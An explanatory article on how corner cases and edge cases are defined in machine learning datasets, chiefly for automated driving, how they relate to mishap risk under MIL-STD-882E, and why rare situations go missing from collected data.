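# Corner cases and edge cases in machine learning datasets and how they contribute to mishap risk

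## Datasets, hazards and mishap risk

Corner cases and edge cases are rare situations that a machine learning system may encounter in use. A corner case is an infrequent combination of individually ordinary conditions, such as ice, dusk and a person in the roadway. An edge case is a rare situation that the system mishandles unless someone has designed or trained for it. Developers build machine learning systems from collected examples, which include few rare situations. A wrong output does little harm in a film recommender, but in a driverless car, a medical scanner or a military drone it can lead to an accident, which safety engineers call a mishap. Most of the public evidence on how that happens comes from automated driving.

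### Learning from examples

Conventional software begins with a written specification of what each function must do with its inputs. Programmers write code to match it, and testers check the code against it. A machine learning component has no such document, and its specification is the set of examples it learned from, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

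To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect street images, and human annotators draw a box around each person, car or bicycle and label it. A training algorithm runs the model on the images, compares the output with the labels, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often many millions) to reduce the average error over the whole collection. It repeats this until further rounds bring little improvement. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the labelled images serve as the specification, and the model may depend on features that no engineer would have chosen. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as critical evidence of a bear. Annotators' mistakes also become part of the specification, because the algorithm has no source for the right answer other than their boxes and labels.

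Developers usually divide their examples into three parts. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters using only the training set. Developers score candidate models on the validation set and use the scores to choose between them, to select settings such as model size, and to decide when to stop training. These choices gradually fit the model to the validation set too, so developers keep a separate test set and use it only at the end, to estimate how often the finished model will be wrong on new examples.

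The quality of the estimate depends on the collection the test images come from. Suppose a developer splits a collection of 100,000 images at random, with 10,000 going to the test set. If a kind of scene appears in only five images, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them will be in the test set. Scenes that nobody photographed will be missing from every part of the split.

The word "validation" can mislead because it means different things in machine learning and safety engineering. Safety engineers use "verification" for checking whether a component meets its specification, and "validation" for checking whether the system is fit for its safety purpose. Testing a model on a validation set doesn't establish either. For the safety work, the National Academies want a team that works independently of the people who train the model, sets its own data requirements and collects its own data.

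Developers determine how many examples a component needs partly by experiment. They train it on increasing amounts of data, plot the accuracy reached with each amount, and use this learning curve to estimate how much data a target accuracy would require. The National Academies say designers should specify the data separately for each kind of scene, because errors do far more harm in some scenes than in others.

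### Input space, training distribution and operational design domain

The input space is the set of all inputs that a system could receive. For a car's camera that means every possible image, which is too much to picture, so it helps to describe a driving scene by a few conditions:

- the road surface is dry, wet or icy;
- the light is day, dusk or night;
- traffic is absent, light or heavy;
- people are absent, on the pavement or in the roadway.

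Four conditions with three values each give 81 combinations. Six more three-valued conditions, such as rain, glare or roadworks, would bring the number to 59,049. Each combination covers countless images, since the person in the roadway may be walking, kneeling or pushing a bicycle. Many vehicles also carry lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of distance measurements, and any camera image could in principle occur with any such cloud. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, and the National Academies conclude that a specification made of examples will always be incomplete.

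Relying on a model in the gaps between its training examples means assuming that its response to an input between two examples will lie between the correct responses to those two. For example, a detector trained on people by day and people at night should also detect people at dusk. The National Academies treat safety as depending on this smoothness, and add that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty achieving it.

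Some situations appear in a dataset more often than others. The training distribution is how often each situation occurs in the data a model learned from. If a company records ordinary commuting in a city with a mild climate, much of the dataset will show dry roads in daylight with nobody in the roadway. The recordings will also show ice on some mornings, dusk every evening and heavy traffic twice a day, but they may include no scene that combines all three with a person in the roadway.

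The distribution also reflects where the data was collected. Medical imaging systems are often trained on scans from a university hospital and then used in hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises. Engineers call any such mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in use a distribution shift.

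Designers can limit what a system must cope with by defining its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road itself. A standards glossary, Standardland's *ODD*, gives the example of a driverless vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. In the scheme of four conditions above, ruling out ice and night cuts the 81 combinations to 36. According to a specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the domain is unlimited only at level 5, the top of the SAE scale.

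According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely inside its operating domain, that it detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough inside the domain may have to narrow the domain.

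Developers choose the domain in which a system is meant to work, but the training data contains only what the collectors happened to record, so the two need not match. A person kneeling on an icy road at dusk can fall within the declared domain and be absent from the data. The developer has then committed to handling a scene for which the model had no training example. New things also keep appearing within the domain. The National Academies describe many of these applications as open worlds, in which a system will encounter vehicles, objects or diseases of kinds that did not exist or had not been recorded when its developers collected the data.

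### Hazard, mishap and risk

To describe the danger a gap in a dataset creates, engineers need terms for harm. The definitions used here come from MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard that applies to both software and hardware. Carmakers and medical device makers follow their own standards, but engineers throughout the safety field consider both how bad an accident would be and how likely it is.

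The standard defines a hazard as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that results in death, injury or illness, the loss of equipment or property, or damage to the environment. The harmful event itself is the mishap. For example, a shuttle bus rolling at 20 miles per hour towards a person its detector has missed is a hazard, and hitting the person is a mishap. If the person steps aside in time, there was a hazard but no mishap. The detector's miss is a causal factor, the standard's term for whatever triggers a hazard. Many misses trigger no hazard, because the object was on a lawn or another sensor detected it.

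Risk combines the severity of a mishap with the probability that it will happen. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) called this "mishap risk". *MIL-STD-882E* (Rodriguez, 2012), a presentation to an industry conference, explained that the 2012 edition shortened the term to "risk" to match the department's acquisition rules, so the two terms mean the same thing. The 2012 edition also dropped "residual mishap risk", the risk left over after all countermeasures. Rodriguez's reason is also relevant to machine learning. The idea had encouraged engineers to close a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it, even though the system had years of service ahead.

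The current text of MIL-STD-882E differs little from that of 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the active and most current version. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Change 1 added provisions on civilian harm and made some minor wording changes. Hales lists no changes to the risk tables. A fuller revision may follow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare an edition 882F if the Pentagon's standardization council approved. The Department of Defense's web page *System Safety Engineering* lists autonomy and artificial intelligence among the reasons system safety methods need further development.

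To rate a hazard, engineers first pick a severity category. A mishap falls in a category if it causes any one kind of harm at the level stated for that category.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant, irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant, reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
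| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate, reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

They then pick a probability level and look up the risk in a matrix. The standard describes the levels in words, and an optional appendix gives example numbers.

| Probability level | Meaning for one item | Example figure | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
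|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often in its life | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
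| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Under 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | None | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Rare cases tend to sit in the lower rows. Even there, a mishap that can kill rates at least Medium until the hazard itself is eliminated (level F), and the Department of Defense does not accept training, warnings or protective equipment as ways to reach that level. The Remote band is so wide that, by the appendix's figures, a developer could make a fatal error 500 times rarer without moving it to a different cell.

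A hypothetical case shows how the matrix works. A driverless shuttle sometimes fails to detect a person kneeling in the roadway at dusk, and its engineers expect one resulting collision every 2 million miles. The severity is Catastrophic because the person may die. Each shuttle will cover 150,000 miles before it wears out, so a collision is unlikely but possible for any single shuttle, which is the wording for Remote. Together, these ratings give the code 1D, which is a Serious risk.

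The appendix's figures count mishaps per unit of exposure, such as miles driven, flight hours or the life of one item, so the risk level depends on the unit chosen. Per mile, the shuttle's mishap rate is 1 in 2 million, which counts as Improbable and makes the risk Medium. Per shuttle lifetime, it is 0.075, or about 1 in 13, which counts as Probable and makes the risk High. Under either label, the same defect would cause about 75 of these collisions over the working lives of a thousand shuttles. The standard requires each programme to document the numerical definitions of probability it uses, because without them a claim that a failure is "improbable" carries little information.

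A system can be right in almost every case and still be high-risk, because accuracy weights all errors equally, while risk depends on how much harm an error can do and how often it recurs over the system's lifetime. If the few errors occur in scenes where someone can die, a large fleet will encounter those scenes repeatedly, even if they are rare.

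## What counts as a corner case and what counts as an edge case

Engineers took the words "edge" and "corner" from aircraft testing. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of conditions it can fly in, which engineers often draw as an area on a chart of airspeed against load factor. Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, and it rises in a tight turn. An aircraft flying straight and level at its maximum speed is at an edge of the envelope. If the pilot also makes the tightest turn the wings can bear, the aircraft is at a corner, where two limits meet.

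The same distinction applies to any machine whose settings have limits. Distortion in a loudspeaker is an edge case if it occurs at full volume, and a corner case if it occurs only at full volume with the bass at maximum and in humid air. Each variable has a minimum and a maximum, so n variables have 2ⁿ corners, which is eight for three variables and 1,024 for ten. Chip manufacturers deliberately test corners by producing batches of silicon wafers at the extremes of the manufacturing process, then running the chips at combinations of extreme temperature and voltage. Testers of other products often skip the corners, because pushing several variables to their limits at once is expensive and they expect few customers to do it.

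An envelope needs a short list of variables, each with a known limit. Driving has some of these, such as speed and rainfall, but a pedestrian's clothing and a road sign's design have no maximum. A camera's pixel brightness values do have fixed limits, but setting them all to the maximum only gives a white image, as can happen when low sun blinds the camera. An unusual scene, such as a person kneeling on an icy road, can have ordinary pixel values. People who work on automated driving therefore kept the terms "corner case" and "edge case" but gave them new meanings, though not always the same ones.

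### Rare values and rare combinations

BSI has changed its definitions of both terms. According to the version history in BSI's *Corner case* (2020), the January 2020 definition of a corner case was a scenario in which two or more values were each within the system's capabilities but together formed a rare condition that challenged those capabilities. The first definition in the version history of BSI's *Edge case* (2022) is similar. It describes an edge case as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the system.

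In mid-2020, BSI removed the reference to the system from both definitions. An edge case became a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario", and a corner case became a rare but plausible combination of such values. The fifth version of the vocabulary, BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), keeps this wording but clarifies that a combination means two or more values. A sixth version, BSI's *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*, now reflects the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, so anyone quoting the definitions in a contract or safety argument should check them there.

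Under the January 2020 wording, a tester had to know how a particular vehicle coped with a scene before calling it an edge case, and a better vehicle would have had fewer edge cases. Since then, the label has depended only on how often something happens. A pedestrian in a gorilla costume is an edge case for every manufacturer, even one whose cars stop for such pedestrians without difficulty. This makes a common list easier to compile, but the list doesn't show which entries are dangerous.

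The current entries are also slightly inconsistent. The definition of a corner case requires the combination to be rare, but the values in it may be ordinary. A note in the edge case entry describes a corner case as "a combination of rare but plausible parameter values", which requires each value to be rare too. The difference matters because ordinary values easily produce rare combinations. Suppose ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a person in the roadway are each present for one hour of driving in ten, independently of the others. All four would then coincide in one hour out of 10,000, which is a corner case by BSI's definition but not by the note.

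### Rare situations that need design work

*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines a corner case as a combination of normal operating parameters. It defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention for the vehicle to handle it reasonably and safely, so whether a situation is an edge case depends on the system as well as on rarity. "Rare" here means that nobody captured the situation in the design or requirements, but it will come up often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. The thousand shuttles in the earlier example would cover 150 million miles in total, so they would meet a scene that occurs once in 10 million miles about 15 times.

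One example of a corner case is an iced-over road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A developer should expect each of these four conditions, but the combination may be rare. It becomes an edge case if the combination affects the system's behaviour in a new way that the separate conditions would not. If the vehicle copes without any special design work, the scene is only a corner case.

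The labels depend on circumstances, such as the city where the scene occurs. The four conditions might coincide on a few mornings a year in a city with a mild climate, but on most winter mornings in a city farther north.

| | The vehicle handles the scene | The vehicle mishandles the scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** (mild city) | It slows down early for the ice, detects the pedestrian and stops. This is a corner case but not an edge case. | Sunlight reflected off the ice hides the pedestrian from the camera, and the vehicle brakes too late. This is a corner case and an edge case. |
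| **Common** (northern city) | It does the same as in the mild city. This is ordinary winter driving. | The glare hides the pedestrian here too, but test drivers see it happen in the first week of winter. This is a known defect, which engineers must fix before launch. |

The bottom right cell reflects Koopman and colleagues' expectation that developers will discover a difficult combination during design if it occurs frequently. This is plausible only if developers test where and when the combination occurs. A company that tests in the northern city from May to September could launch with the defect still in place. As Koopman and colleagues say, the edge cases that remain after normal design work can depend on the operational design domain, the test plan and chance, since some corner cases will happen to turn up in the training data or field trials and others won't.

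Many edge cases involve no combination. The paper's examples include a unique road sign, an unexpected kind of animal on a highway, and a light haze that makes a perception system fail although a human driver would hardly notice it. Light haze isn't rare in many places, so that example fits awkwardly with the paper's own definition. But the paper also says that something is an edge case because it unexpectedly activates a defect in the requirements, the design or the implementation. The haze meets that test, which depends more on surprise than on frequency.

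By this definition, a scene also stops being an edge case once engineers have identified it and dealt with it, even though it is as rare as before. A list of edge cases in this sense therefore applies only to one version of one system in one place. Another company can use the list for test ideas, but it can't assume that its own vehicles fail in the same scenes or that they handle every scene missing from the list.

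### Any input that causes an error

Some machine learning researchers define corner cases without reference to rarity. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for making neural networks safer, with contributors from German research institutes, carmakers and parts suppliers. It notes that some researchers use the term for rare combinations of input values and others for erroneous behaviour. The survey adopts the second usage and counts any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour as a corner case. It adds that corner cases arguably need not be rare, though rare inputs may well be harder for a model.

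This usage suits automated searches for failures, as two of the tools in the survey show. DeepTest alters a driving image in a way that shouldn't affect the steering angle, such as changing the contrast. If the steering angle changes, the tool has found a corner case. DeepXplore gives the same image to three neural networks, then changes the image step by step to make their outputs differ more. When the networks give different labels, the altered image counts as a corner case. A program can check both conditions without data on how often a scene occurs on real roads, and DeepXplore doesn't need a person to label the altered image.

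For the same reason, the tools can produce images that no car will ever record. BSI's definitions exclude such images, because a value or combination of values has to be plausible as well as rare. An implausible image can still expose a weakness in a network, but that weakness adds to mishap risk only if it also affects scenes that occur in use.

The two usages can make a test report ambiguous. If a company writes that it ran its software on 10,000 corner cases, in BSI's sense it chose 10,000 rare combinations, and the software may have handled all of them. In the sense used by Houben and colleagues, it collected 10,000 failures. Their corner case is closer to what Koopman, Kane and Black call an edge case, except that it can involve a common condition such as rain.

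### Levels of difficulty for a detector

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) wanted software that recognises corner cases in camera images, either to give a warning in the car or to select training data in the laboratory. In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, they adopted a definition from Bolte and colleagues, who had also built a detector that scores video frames. Under this definition, a corner case is present when there is "a non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". A suitcase would count if it were in the car's lane, but not if it were behind a garden fence.

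They sort corner cases into five levels, in order of how complex they are to detect in theory, with the simplest first.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | The image itself, in whole or in part | The setting sun overexposes the picture; a leaf sticks to the windscreen; some pixels are dead |
| Domain | The general setting | Snow lies piled along the streets; a car from continental Europe arrives in Britain, where traffic keeps left |
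| Object | A single thing of an unfamiliar kind | A bear stands in a residential street; a person crosses with a wheeled walking frame |
| Scene | Familiar things in an unusual place or number | A tree has fallen across the road; a demonstration fills the city centre |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

A single image can be enough to detect corner cases on the first four levels. Detecting one on the scenario level requires a sequence of images, because a photograph of a person beside a trailer doesn't show whether that person is about to step into the road.

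The order of the levels is a poor guide to danger. Breitenstein and colleagues divide the scenario level into three kinds. Risky scenarios, such as overtaking a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane, could lead to a collision but resemble situations in the model's training data. Anomalous scenarios, such as the person behind the trailer, are both unfamiliar and dangerous. Novel scenarios are unfamiliar but add no danger. For example, a car can safely drive over a railway crossing with open gates even if its perception software was never trained on one. Corner cases on the lowest level can also be dangerous, since a blinding sun can hide a pedestrian completely.

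Not all the examples are rare. The list includes an evening traffic jam, a car parked on the pavement and a busy street on a dark, rainy night, all of which a city driver might see in one trip home. The scheme also treats dead pixels as a corner case, though a safety engineer might record them as a broken camera. It describes how an image can differ from what is normal for a perception system, not how often such images occur.

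### A formula with a weight for relevance

Bolte's definition leaves open what makes an object or a location relevant. Researchers in automated driving have since proposed a formula that puts a number on it. For a model that chooses between a few possible answers, an input x is a corner case if

min over ŷ of Σ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) > τ

where the sum runs over every possible right answer y. (If the answer is a continuous quantity, such as a distance, an integral replaces the sum.) The terms have these meanings:

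- x is the input, such as one camera image.
- y is the right answer, which the model doesn't know, and ŷ is the answer it gives.
- p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer, given the image.
- l(y, ŷ) is the loss, a penalty for answering ŷ when the right answer is y.
- c is the context, such as the distance to the object or the weather.
- w(x, y, c) is the weight, which expresses how much a mistake would matter in that context.
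- "min over ŷ" means taking the answer with the lowest expected penalty.
- τ is a threshold that the engineers choose.

Suppose an image shows a dark shape on the road, with a 10 percent probability of being a person and a 90 percent probability of being a rubbish bag. A right answer has a loss of 0, and a wrong answer has a loss of 1 multiplied by the weight of that mistake. If every mistake has a weight of 1, the better answer is "bag", with an expected loss of 0.1. Now suppose the shape is 8 metres ahead, and the engineers give a missed person at that distance a weight of 50. "Bag" then has an expected loss of 50 × 0.1 = 5, and "person" has one of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the shape is a corner case because even the better answer has an expected loss above the threshold. The same shape 150 metres away, where a miss has a weight of only 1, is not a corner case because the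 minimum falls back to 0.1. Without the weights, the formula would pick out any image close to the boundary between two classes, whether or not a mistake there could hurt anyone.

What the formula measures depends on where p(y | x) comes from. If it is the true probability, the formula measures uncertainty that no model could remove. For example, a startled pedestrian at the kerb may freeze or jump into the road, and recording more startled pedestrians won't settle which this one will do. But the researchers also describe corner cases in words, as inputs of which more training examples should improve the model, and a formula based on the true probability would pick out the wrong inputs for that purpose.

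In practice engineers have to use the model's own estimate, which can fail in the opposite way. Houben and colleagues report that neural networks often give confident answers to images unlike their training data. Suppose the dark shape is a person kneeling in a posture the model has never seen, and the model puts the probability of a person at 0.001. The expected loss of answering "bag" is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, far below the threshold, so the formula classes the image as ordinary even though the car is about to hit somebody. Engineers can calibrate a model by adjusting its probabilities until they match how often it is right, but the adjustment relies on a validation set and is no longer reliable once the inputs in use differ from that set.

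So the formula finds inputs where the model has low confidence and a mistake would matter. These inputs are useful, but they don't include the mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

### Gaps in the training data

In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman moved away from the definition he had published with Kane and Black. He now suggests calling something an edge case if it is under-represented in the training data or missing from it, whether or not it is rare in the world. People wearing shorts in winter, ice cream trucks in winter and high-visibility vests can all be edge cases. The vests may be missing because a company kept its data collection away from construction zones. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained on data from rain or roadworks,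 where people wear yellow.

Koopman distinguishes several ways data can be missing. If a company has recorded only dry roads and wet roads, a road still damp after rain lies between the two groups, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both groups, so the model has no basis for a response. Oil or sand on a dry road is among the conditions the company set out to record, but it is too rare to appear in the recordings.

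The gap may also be a missing combination of objects. A training set will contain pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a driver must respond differently to the same three objects depending on how they go together. If a person rests a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait to see whether the person wants to cross, and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

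This definition changes two cells of the icy-road table. In the northern city the scene is common, but if the company trained its model on data from a desert, the failure there is an edge case too. In the mild city the scene is an edge case even if the car handles it perfectly, because the data contained hardly any examples. The later definition requires only that something might go wrong, whereas the 2019 definition required that the case need special design work.

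Koopman also writes that, unless there was an equipment defect, every mistake by an automated vehicle is "by definition" the result of an edge case, a situation for which the vehicle was "under-trained". This doesn't follow from the definition. A model can get a scene wrong even when the training data contains many examples of it. Annotators may have labelled those examples badly, or the model may be too small to learn the difference between two similar signs. Two scenes may also look identical to the sensors but require different responses.

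The claim is true by definition only if "under-trained" means having had less training than the system needed to get the scene right. Every mistake would then prove that there was an edge case, and no observation could count against the claim. Saying that a car hit a barrier because it met an edge case would only mean that it hit the barrier because it made a mistake, so the label would not explain the crash. The label also could not help anyone predict a crash, since nobody could apply it until the car had failed.

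Koopman expects disagreement, which he attributes in a footnote to doubts about whether the training can be improved. He shares some of these doubts, noting that further training doesn't always fix an edge case and citing the robotaxi company Waymo's difficulties with school buses. But this makes the circularity worse. If a model still fails after its developers have added many examples of a scene, one can insist that it is still under-trained, but then "under-trained" just means that it fails. Or one can admit that the scene is now well represented and that the failure has another cause.

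The definition is more useful if a developer decides what counts as under-represented before looking at the errors. For example, the developer could sort 100,000 training images into the 81 combinations of road conditions described earlier, call a combination under-represented if it has fewer than 200 images, and then compare error rates above and below that threshold on new recordings. If the errors are concentrated below the threshold, the label helps predict them, and the counts show which scenes need more data. If the model also fails often on combinations with thousands of images, the claim about every mistake is false for that model, and its engineers should check the labels, the sensors or the design.

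The result would depend on how much detail the developer uses to describe a scene. With 81 combinations, 100,000 images average about 1,235 per combination. With ten conditions, there are 59,049 combinations and an average of fewer than two images for each, so almost every combination is under-represented. With enough detail, every scene is unique. The right level of detail can't be determined from the data alone, so the developer has to judge which differences could change what the car should do. Such differences are easy to overlook, as the example of the people in yellow coats shows.

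The claim is more persuasive as a rule about responsibility. Koopman objects to companies that use "edge case" as an excuse, and a developer controls the training data but not the weather. But such a rule only assigns responsibility for a failure and doesn't explain what caused it.

### Which definition to use

The definitions require different information, and this largely decides what each is good for.

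| Definition | What one must know to apply it | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Flight envelope | The limits of each variable | Bench tests of cameras, brakes and other parts with known limits |
| BSI, since mid-2020 | How often a value or combination occurs | Lists of scenarios that manufacturers, insurers and regulators can share |
| Koopman and colleagues | How often a situation occurs, and whether the system copes without special design | Deciding which rare situations need engineering work |
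| Houben and colleagues | What correct behaviour would be | Automated searches for failures |
| Breitenstein and colleagues | How an image or sequence departs from the normal | Choosing detection methods and planning recordings |
| Relevance-weighted loss | Probabilities, weights and a threshold | Ranking images for labelling and retraining |
| Koopman, 2026 | What the training set contains | Checking a dataset for gaps before the system goes into use |

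Estimating mishap risk requires knowing both how often a situation occurs and how often the system mishandles it. A vehicle might meet one scene every 100,000 miles and mishandle it one time in 20. It might meet another every 1,000 miles and mishandle it one time in 2,000. Each produces one mishandled encounter every 2 million miles, so the risk is the same if the consequences are equally severe. A list of rare combinations would include only the first scene. A developer who sorts scenes into "handled" and "mishandled" after a few dozen trials would probably label the second "handled", because 50 trials have less than a 3 percent chance of showing even one failure.

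## Why rare situations are missing from collected data

Developers have to start from recordings to judge how often a vehicle will encounter a scene, but many rare situations are missing from those recordings. Some could have been recorded but are missing by chance, because they are too infrequent for the amount of data collected. Others are missing because of selection, meaning that the way people gathered or processed the data excluded them. More recording of the same kind will eventually fill gaps left by chance, but it may never fill those left by selection.

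### Gaps left by chance

Suppose a situation occurs in a fraction p of all scenes, and a developer collects N scenes independently of one another. Any one scene lacks the situation with probability 1 − p. For the whole dataset to lack it, all N scenes must lack it, so the probabilities multiply:

P(absent) = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

The approximation is good when p is small. The product pN is the expected number of examples. The chance that the dataset contains no example is 37 percent if pN is 1 and 5 percent if it is 3.

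A scene with an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a person in the roadway combines four conditions. If each is present in 1 scene in 100, independently of the others, all four coincide in 1 scene in 100 million. A dataset of 10 million scenes would contain 0.1 examples on average, and about 90 percent of such datasets would contain none. If each condition were five times as common, at 1 scene in 20, the combination would be 625 times as common, at 1 scene in 160,000, and a dataset of the same size would contain about 62 examples on average.

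Real conditions are seldom independent. Ice forms mostly on winter mornings, when the sun is low and people are driving to work. Suppose ice is present in 1 scene in 100, the sun is low in 1 in 10 of the icy scenes, traffic is heavy in 1 in 5 of those, and a person is in the roadway in 1 in 100 of the scenes with all three conditions. The combination then occurs in 1 scene in 500,000, so 10 million scenes should contain 20 examples, rather than the 0.1 expected if the conditions were independent. But if people stay indoors on such mornings, and a person is in the roadway in only 1 in 10,000 of the scenes with the other three conditions, the expected number falls to 0.2.

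*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) reports a negative correlation in 1,104 hours of simulated city driving, where heavy traffic never coincided with a yield sign. The three maps had only one junction with such a sign, on a small side road. Two conditions can also be almost the same event. *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021), a paper on training data for naval weapons, points out that a smile moves both sides of the mouth, so the two sides are not separate attributes. If people smile in 1 photograph in 10, multiplying the frequencies for the two sides would give 1 in 100 instead of the correct 1 in 10.

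The formula also requires independent examples, and a dataset may have far fewer of those than its size suggests. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of unusual driving scenes that Waymo has published. Each camera takes ten images a second, so a 20-second clip contains 200 images of much the same scene. At that rate, ten million images would come from only 50,000 clips. If the combination occurs in 1 in 160,000 clips, the developer should expect 0.3 icy-road clips, and about 73 percent of such datasets would have none.

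A dataset needs about N = 3/p randomly drawn scenes for a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of a situation that occurs with probability p per scene. A simulation by Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, provides a check on this rule. They sorted scenes from German motorways into categories, added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency, and drew scenes at random until every category had appeared. The rule predicts about 3,000 draws for an imaginary category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and an artificial dataset of 15 categories from earlier work had needed 2,991. The motorway data, with 253 categories, needed 35,773 because some of those categories were rarer than 1 in 1,000. These figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations,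 while their precision target required trillions.

They infer that a dataset of the required size contains, with 95 percent confidence, every category more frequent than the imaginary one. That holds if only one category might be missing. Suppose there are 1,000 unknown kinds of scene, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000. A dataset of 30,000 scenes has a 95 percent chance of including any particular one, but it will miss about 50 of them. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a simple correction, which divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error by the number of events. For 1,000 kinds of scene, this raises the required dataset size from 30,000 scenes to about 99,000.

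### Lottery tickets and heavy tails

Koopman illustrates the problem with Powerball, an American lottery whose top prize goes to 1 ticket in 292,201,338. Someone who tries to learn the payoffs from a million tickets has a 99.7 percent chance of seeing no top prize, and so no evidence that the prize exists. They would need about 875 million tickets for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Koopman calls a severe car crash an inverse lottery win because it is rare per mile but matters more than all the uneventful miles around it.

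Nobody has a complete list of the situations a vehicle can meet on the road, with the odds of each. Their distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many situations are each very rare but together make up a substantial share of encounters. Suppose 3 percent of a vehicle's encounters are unusual, split equally among three groups. The first group has 100 kinds of situation that each occur once in 10,000 encounters, the second has 10,000 kinds that each occur once in a million, and the third has a million kinds that each occur once in 100 million. The absence formula then gives the share of future encounters that will be of a kind missing from the data.

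| Encounters recorded | Future encounters of a kind not in the data |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 million | 1.4% |
| 10 million | 0.9% |
| 100 million | 0.4% |

A thousand times as much data cuts the unseen share only to about a fifth. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which introduces a set of driving scenes from roadworks, points out that each additional hour of fleet driving yields mostly common scenarios, so rare ones become increasingly expensive to collect.

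In a Waymo study, Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to search 6,391,012 miles of the company's recent driving logs for unusual scenes, such as difficult roadworks, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. The rules selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1 percent. Human reviewers kept about 30 percent of those, which left 0.03 percent of the total, or roughly one mile in 3,000. This figure covers all the categories together, so any single kind of scene is rarer still. The search could also have missed scenes in which Waymo's software failed to detect the unusual object, because the rules relied on labels that the software had produced automatically.

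Schallau and colleagues found that situations in their simulated drives were just as unevenly distributed. They divided the driving into 113,767 segments and classified each by its combination of road features and traffic. Of the 175 combinations they observed, 15 accounted for three-quarters of the segments. When they added weather and time of day to the classification, the drives covered only 26 percent of the possible combinations and left 3,702 unseen.

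### Estimating the unseen share

A developer can't count what a dataset lacks, but can estimate how much of the future it will fail to cover. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good–Turing estimate is

unseen share ≈ f₁ / N

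where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among N examples.

Suppose a company's cars record 1,000 objects lying in the road: 400 plastic bags, 300 cardboard boxes, 160 pieces of tyre, 100 branches and 40 objects that are each the only one of their kind, such as a ladder and a mattress. The estimated chance that the next object will be of a kind the company has never recorded is the share of these one-off objects, 40/1,000, or about 1 in 25.

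This works because an object picked at random from the 1,000 has a 4 percent chance of being one of the 40 that are the only examples of their kind, and so of being new to a dataset of the other 999. The next object on the road is compared with 1,000 objects instead of 999, which makes little difference, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 4 percent.

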